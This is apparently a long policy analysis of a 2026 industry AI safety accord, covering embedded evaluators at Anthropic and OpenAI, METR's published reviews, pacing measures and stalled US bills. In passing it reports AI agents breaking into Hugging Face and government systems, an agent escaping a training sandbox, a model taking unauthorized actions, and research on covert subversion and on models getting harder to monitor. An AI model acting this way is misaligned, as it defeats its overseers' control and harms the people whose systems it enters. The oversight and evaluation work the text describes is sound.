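The team's six members have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Outside testers used to get far less access, often to a finished model shortly before its release.

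*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

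Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR. It was in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be an unusually motivated evaluator because AI agents have broken into its systems, though those agents were OpenAI's.

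### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of employee-like access. Ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix what assessors found before they published it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept a delay of this kind because attackers can use an unfixed weakness. The delay is harder to justify when assessors find that a model is deceptive, because attackers can't exploit that in the same way and fixing it may take many months.

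OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal.

**Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", a model covertly working against its developers' control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

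METR's first task at OpenAI is to examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

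**Transluce**, the lab that found traces of OpenAI's agents on government websites in September, will start a six-week pilot in early December. It will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is a good sign of its independence, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that recently considered buying it. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer,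 but most of it is closer to the Accord's first layer, the company's own controls, than to an outside audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

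Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of those, so under these terms Transluce could not tell the public about the next such model. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. This is close to what the Accord's fourth layer calls for, and it would benefit the public even if the full report is never published, provided the directors act on the findings.

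### The two companies' terms compared

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | A defined task for each assessor |
| Payment | No fee, but METR uses free tokens | METR and Transluce take no fee. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
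| Veto | None over METR's conclusions | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR's first reports came out three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information |
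| Link to the Accord | Named in the announcement | OpenAI presents the program as meeting its commitments |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for an evaluator, mainly because METR can pursue any lead it finds, while an assessor with a fixed task at OpenAI has to ask before pursuing one outside that task.

Critics of OpenAI's program focused on the limits on what assessors can learn from staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors really seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

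That rule would matter most for employees like the two who warned executives about weak monitoring months before the summer's attack. Someone in that position might go to an outside assessor because the executives hadn't listened, but the assessor would have to involve the company. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

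OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Some caution is also defensible, because six outsiders reading all the company's messages would see a lot that has nothing to do with safety.

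Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met its obligations under the Accord but had fallen short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but not the earlier promise. The Accord's looser wording may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than its chief executive had offered. That would run against the Accord's aim of raising standards, though OpenAI's program is still a pilot and may grow.

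### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before the October agreement, and some of its findings were critical. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

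In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines how Anthropic assessed the danger of misaligned models. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the company's internal report.

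The first results of the deeper access came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic couldn't veto the conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

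METR's November review had many redactions and its October review had none, even though METR had stronger formal rights in November. This is probably because deeper access gave METR more secrets to redact. Public reports may therefore become harder to check as evaluators learn more.

The redactions didn't keep METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had little reason to welcome that judgment, since it was relying on its reputation for safety to sell shares that would begin trading two weeks later.

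On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, including an estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

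Byrne's committee had no practical way to check that estimate. It had to trust METR, which makes METR's own independence more important.

### Whether METR is too close to the companies

A month before the agreement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not. The essay says METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

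METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks that under accountants' rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

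METR is, though, financially more independent of the companies it evaluates than an auditor is of a paying client. METR explains on its website that it is funded by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses many free tokens, the units in which companies charge for their models' output, and would have to buy them or do less research if the companies stopped providing them.

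The social ties are more of a worry. Somebody who has argued about AI risk with Anthropic's staff for years may share their assumptions and find their reasoning more natural than an outsider would. But few people can examine a training run, and many of them have worked with, studied with or lived near the companies' employees. Excluding them all might leave only evaluators who are independent but don't understand what they're examining. METR's May and November reviews suggest that the ties haven't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic in public, although outsiders can't tell what it chose to leave out.

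Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Amodei's essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because they work for the government and the law gives them access. METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic, and its main remedy in a serious dispute would be to leave and say why. That threat has some force for now, because Anthropic has advertised the arrangement and losing METR would embarrass it. A company with several other evaluators could more easily accept the loss.

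METR's size will become a bigger problem if more companies want it, since it is already working with two of the six signatories.

### The other signatories and the accounting firms

Google and Meta have also let METR examine their models, but before the Accord existed, in a month-long pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. A month's assessment of four companies can't replace a team that stays, but it shows that Google and Meta can grant deep access when they choose to.

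Neither company seems to have announced an embedded team since the signing, and xAI and Nvidia don't seem to have either. Those two are also missing from METR's list of past partners. All four companies have accepted the end-of-year deadline for hiring outside auditors. Some may turn to accounting and consulting firms because so few specialist groups exist.

EY, one of those firms, published *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026) on 1 October, two days after the lunch. It told businesses that they now had to prove their AI was trustworthy, and recommended independent assurance. EY published its advice to boards about the Accord in November.

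Desai reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined with a company called AIUC to offer a product that combines two existing checks. SOC 2 is a widely used report on how a technology company protects its customers' data, and AIUC-1 is a certification that involves technical tests of AI agents every quarter. Quarterly testing suits fast-changing models much better than a yearly visit. But both checks were developed for companies that sell software to other businesses, and a frontier developer's most dangerous work happens long before it has anything to sell.

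Accounting firms have advantages such as thousands of trained staff, insurance, written rules on conflicts of interest, and long practice at following up evidence. Desai concedes that this experience doesn't qualify them to assess every part of an AI system, and that technical evaluators lack auditing experience. The Accord lets a company hire only one of the two, though a sensible company would hire both.

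Big firms also have commercial ties that METR lacks. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to work with Claude. Accenture therefore gains when businesses trust Claude, and Anthropic has now made Accenture one of its evaluators. American rules would bar a financial auditor from having a close business relationship like this with a client. Those rules don't cover AI evaluations, so the arrangement is legal, and Accenture's engineers may do excellent work. But Desai wants evaluators to disclose and manage such ties, and this one is a reason to give METR's findings more weight than Accenture's.

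### When the models get harder to monitor

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on the day of the signing, argued that embedded assessors are needed because tests of a finished model come too late to catch something like the Hugging Face attack. It also argued that many risks depend on how a company responds when a model misbehaves, which an outsider can't see by testing the model alone.

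Access may not be enough, however. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An auditor who confirms in March that a company can spot deception by reading a model's chain of thought can't assume the same of the model the company releases in June. Auditors may have to answer Apollo's last question at OpenAI, whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion, again for each new model.

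A favorable report is also less informative when models are harder to monitor. If an evaluator finds no misbehavior, the model may have behaved well or may have hidden its misbehavior, and even a fully independent evaluator would face the same doubt. Staged violations like those in the example above help, because the evaluator knows how many there were and can count how many the monitor missed.

Good records also help. In August, before the Accord, Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and somebody truly independent verifies them. He was writing about a bill in Congress, but the Accord doesn't require such records either. Without them, an embedded assessor who arrives in December has to reconstruct what happened in July from whatever the company saved.

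### What would show that an evaluator is independent

A favorable report is weak evidence of an evaluator's independence, since a captured evaluator might write the same report as an honest one. The most convincing evidence would be an evaluator publishing a finding that the company had resisted, on a model the company was about to release, and keeping its access afterwards. METR's November disagreement with Anthropic comes close, but it concerned models from July and didn't impede a launch.

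A company could also make its own promises more credible by borrowing a rule for listed companies. A listed American company that changes its financial auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with that auditor. The six signatories could promise to do the same for their AI evaluators, which would make it harder to drop one quietly after a bad report. They could sign contracts for several years at a fixed fee, so that an evaluator doesn't have to worry about renewal while writing its report.

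Checking the evaluators' work would be better still. A government body such as the AI Security Institute could examine the same evidence as METR, without redactions, and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. Or a company could let a third party plant a few known weaknesses in its monitoring and see which evaluators found them. This would cost far less than a full audit and would quickly distinguish evaluators that sample alerts from those that stage violations.

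Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, and the most revealing part of its report may be the list of requests that OpenAI refused. A short list would suggest either that OpenAI was generous or that Transluce asked for little. The two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI refuses access to something important, Transluce reports the refusal, and OpenAI still goes ahead with the fuller assessment, that will be better evidence of independence than anything in the contract.

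## What the six companies have done since signing

The Accord's first deadline, for hiring auditors, is 31 December, so no company has missed one yet. The control standards and the board committees' meetings are due in January. Outsiders can read the evaluators' reports and some of their contracts. The other three layers are internal, and the companies don't have to tell anyone what they have set up. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced the most since September, but much of it concerns the pace of development, which the Accord doesn't mention.

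### What each company had and what it has added

**Anthropic** had much of this structure a year before the Accord. In October 2025 it published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the people relying on it. METR reviewed the report, as did Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find flaws in the company's safety arguments. Anthropic had also interrupted training before. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported one such pause four weeks before the White House lunch.

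In late November Amodei said that Anthropic had recently held back new frontier models from general release because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, weren't good enough. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. That restriction suggests how Anthropic interprets the Accord's vague term "deployment", since it evidently thought a model needed controls before employees used it freely. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a board safety committee.

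**OpenAI** has had such a committee since 2024, with the power to hold back a model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards and advises executives. Both bodies existed in June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and OpenAI let the run continue. So a company can have every body the Accord describes and still fail in the way the Accord was meant to prevent. Outsiders don't know whether the committee heard about the alert or the employees' emails at the time.

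**Google** published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and several internal councils review its most capable models. These councils are mostly senior people who decide whether a model is safe enough, which is different from testing who answers a fake alert. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent, has an audit and compliance committee that could take on the Accord's reports. Google doesn't seem to have announced a new team or committee since the signing.

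**Meta** has come closest to testing the Accord's board committee, though for privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion and accept an order requiring an independent privacy committee of its board and regular checks by an outside assessor. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the order and said the assessor had found gaps in its privacy program. Meta rejected the accusation. It is encouraging that the assessor could find problems even though Meta was paying for the work. But the board committee hadn't prevented those problems, and the FTC could act on them only because Meta was under a legal order.

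**xAI** had the least in place when it signed. It finished its safety policy in August 2025, and it now shares a board with SpaceX, which also makes rockets and runs a satellite network. A committee drawn from that board would need members with time for AI. xAI doesn't seem to have named any committee members or described a team that checks its controls.

| Company | In place before the Accord | Announced since, apart from evaluators | Still unclear |
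|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety policy and an internal team that challenges risk reports | Paused releases, limits on staff use of a model, staff moved to safety work | Which directors will receive the reports |
| OpenAI | Safety policy, advisory group and board safety committee | Proposed capability limits and published training measurements | Whether staff warnings now reach the committee |
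| Google | Safety policy, internal councils and board audit committee | No new body apparent | Who tests whether the controls work |
| Meta | Safety policy and board privacy committee | No new body apparent | Whether an existing committee will take on AI safety |
| xAI | Safety policy | No new body apparent | Who is on the review team and the committee |
| Nvidia | A method for assessing its own models' risks | No new body apparent | Whether any of its models counts as frontier |

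The gaps in the table don't prove neglect. The Accord doesn't require an announcement, so a company could have set up a good review team in October without telling anyone. But customers and legislators can't credit a company for work they don't know about.

### Why Nvidia is a special case

Nvidia mainly sells chips, while the Accord's duties fall on companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia also trains models, including the Nemotron family, but it lets anyone download them. Once a customer runs a copy on its own computers, Nvidia can't see what the model does, so it can hardly keep the promise to monitor models during deployment. It can still monitor them during training and test them before release.

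Nvidia has much more influence over AI through its chips, which several of the other signatories use to train their models. The Accord has no provision for chipmakers to find out what their customers are training or to report unusually large orders. Nvidia also stands to lose sales if the industry slows down. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Parekh (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day, and that Huang had taken the opposite view two days before it.

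A clean record at Nvidia would therefore be weak evidence of how well the Accord works, especially if none of the company's models counts as frontier. Nvidia has still accepted the deadline for hiring an auditor, which may first have to decide what, if anything, it needs to audit.

### The meetings on shared standards

Only one meeting of all six companies since the lunch seems to have become public. It was with officials, and the administration's Super Intelligence Force obtained the companies' deadlines there. The minimum standards are due by 31 January, but if the companies have met on their own to write standards, they haven't published an agenda or a draft.

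Most of the six companies already had ways to work together on safety before they signed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and Meta and Amazon joined the next year. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia also attended a White House meeting on 4 August, called to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models.

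The Accord adds xAI and Nvidia, neither of which founded or joined the Forum in those years, and sets a date. The date may be more useful than the promise to meet, because discussions among competitors can go on for years without one.

### Anthropic slows its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to gain time for work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects.

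Some press reports confused this delay with the paused releases. The delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, while the paused releases involve existing models that are on hold until better filters are ready.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

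Both judgments can be right, because six weeks is a large part of a commercial lead but a small part of the time before AI becomes dangerous. The estimate also measures only how much the delay slows AI. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it.

The other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to keep AI from improving its successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic describes this as an experiment, and Amodei would like a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

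A 14-day wait delays progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each new model makes research 10% faster than the last. In 14 days without the new model, the company does work that would have taken about 12.7 days with it, so it loses about 1.3 days. These losses add up only if the company waits again for every new model. Lifland estimates that waiting every time would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, in the older sense, by 37 days.

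These numbers depend on a model of events nobody has seen, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They still suggest that the wait, though modest, would do more to slow AI than the better-publicized training delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in a company practicing the technique before having to rely on it.

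Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have valued the caution, or they may have agreed with the forecasters that the delay would change very little.

### OpenAI's proposed limits, and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

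The Accord has no thresholds, so OpenAI's proposal would fill its largest gap. But Altman and Brockman didn't suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until someone answers those questions, OpenAI has not given up anything by making the proposal.

OpenAI did put itself at some disadvantage when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity and published the company's own figures, which show competitors how far it has got. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower figures are better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity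 of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought perplexity was a good candidate for one such measure. A METR employee he quotes preferred it to counting computing power, because companies are learning to get more out of the same computers.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains these drawbacks and includes his numbers.

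Perplexity does not capture the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

A company could also cheat by changing its training method. According to Kaplan, this can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model any less capable.

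His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from Anthropic's reply, that companies held back by the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

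The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are a strong argument against using perplexity as the only measure. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than the criticism suggests. Kaplan would also measure a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. Evaluators could test all of these, though a company would have to trust its rivals to run the tests honestly. This public exchange is the closest the six companies have come so far to the work on common standards they promised, but only two of them have taken part.

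### Incidents disclosed since the signing

Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman used their November post to explain why OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September. During training, an agent had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

None of the six companies seems to have disclosed a break-in that happened after 29 September. It is too early to say whether this is because their controls have improved. OpenAI's agents visited government websites months before the public heard about it, and outsiders found some of the traces first. An incident from October might not come to light until the spring, and the Accord doesn't require the company involved to report it.

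### What the Accord changed

The safety policies, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's internal reviewers all predate the Accord, so it can't have caused them. It probably had little influence on the steps on pacing either. Amodei cites the Accord in his November essay only as having "advocated similar steps across the industry" after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators on its own. He presents the training delay and the 14-day wait as first steps towards the law he wants. Constantin traces OpenAI's proposal to earlier calls, including Altman's September speech to the UN Security Council. The word "shared" in Pachocki's post links to Amodei's first essay.

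Both companies had other reasons to be careful that autumn. Their agents had broken into other people's systems, the FTC was investigating them, several states were suing OpenAI, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. Any of these would probably have led to some new safeguards even without the accord.

The Accord's effect is easier to see in the December deadlines, which all six companies accepted and which closely follow its layers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the deadline for auditors mostly confirms what they were already doing. Google and Meta had given METR access for a month but hadn't announced a lasting arrangement, and xAI and Nvidia had even less experience of outside checks. It is hard to think of a reason other than the Accord why those four would have promised to hire auditors in the same month. If xAI also appoints a review team and a committee of directors this winter,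 that will be largely because of the Accord, since little in xAI's earlier conduct suggested it would do so on its own.

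## Whether Congress, federal agencies or the states will make binding rules

On the day of the White House lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to approve a bill that would create a federal AI safety board and set stronger checks than the Accord's. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. By early December, Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI safety.

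The companies face some binding rules. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, and in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But no general federal law sets out in advance what every frontier developer must do.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Warner wanted an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

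A reporting deadline might have helped with some of the summer's incidents. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki, for example. But access 45 days before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, as the June vetting framework did.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. Senators mostly use it for uncontroversial business, though they sometimes use it to make an opponent object in public. Warner almost certainly didn't expect to succeed, because the bill was so new that it didn't have a number yet. Since a single objection was enough to stop it, nobody knows how many senators would have voted for it.

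Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges", and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, but said Congress shouldn't legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

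The complaint about haste is fair, because technical rules are easy to get wrong and the bill was brand new. It would be more convincing if Cruz had offered an alternative. He was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they hadn't released it by mid-September.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their value. He thought Congress should return to the subject in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

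### Kennedy's kill switch

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had failed in the same way on 16 September, thirteen days before the lunch. He asked for unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the failed attempt the latest case of Congress trying and failing to advance AI legislation.

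Kennedy's bill would have required any company selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to shut the model down. Paul thought the requirement was too open-ended and could apply to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

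The next day Paul told reporters that regulating "an entire industry" in a single day would be "crazy". Kennedy said Senate Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

Better drafting could address Paul's example, since a threshold like California's would exclude nearly all medical software. A bigger weakness is that a kill switch only helps if somebody uses it, and OpenAI let its agents continue after the alert in June. Kennedy feared a later danger, that a model would improve itself until people could no longer control it. A switch might matter more then, though such a model might also find ways around it.

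### Why no bill was ready

House Speaker Johnson had opposed regulation well before the lunch. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated, and said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The only moratorium among the main bills before Congress was Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, so Johnson's argument against a moratorium didn't apply to audits or incident reports.

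Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". Few Republicans in Congress want to cast a difficult vote for a bill that he may veto.

Supporters of regulation also disagreed about what to pass. Besides Kennedy's and Sanders's proposals, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal called for the Energy Department to test advanced models. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require kill switches and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three Senate bills then in the news.

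By 16 September, Congress's chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. That day, two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The leaders did not bring a bill to the floor.

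In September, Congress lacked the votes, the text and the time to pass a law, so the Accord didn't stop one that was about to pass. It may still have made a later law harder to pass.

### The state laws at stake

The hardest dispute is over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Only Congress can settle it, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

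The most important state laws here are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all apply to frontier developers. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

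California already requires more disclosure from these companies than the Accord calls for. California's reporting deadlines are also shorter than those in Warner's bill, so a federal law that copied the bill's deadlines and overrode state laws would give companies more time to report than they have now.

The White House (2026) published a legislative framework on 20 March that asks Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. States could not regulate AI development, because the administration considers it "inherently interstate". They could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework also asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body. If Congress enacted the framework unchanged, SB 53 would probably be overridden, and no regulator would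 replace the one California has.

There is a good argument for a single national rule. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everybody, including people who can't vote there. Filling in different states' reporting forms also takes time that safety staff could spend on safety. But only state legislatures have passed frontier safety laws in the United States, and Congress could remove those laws much faster than it could agree on good replacements. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

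### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

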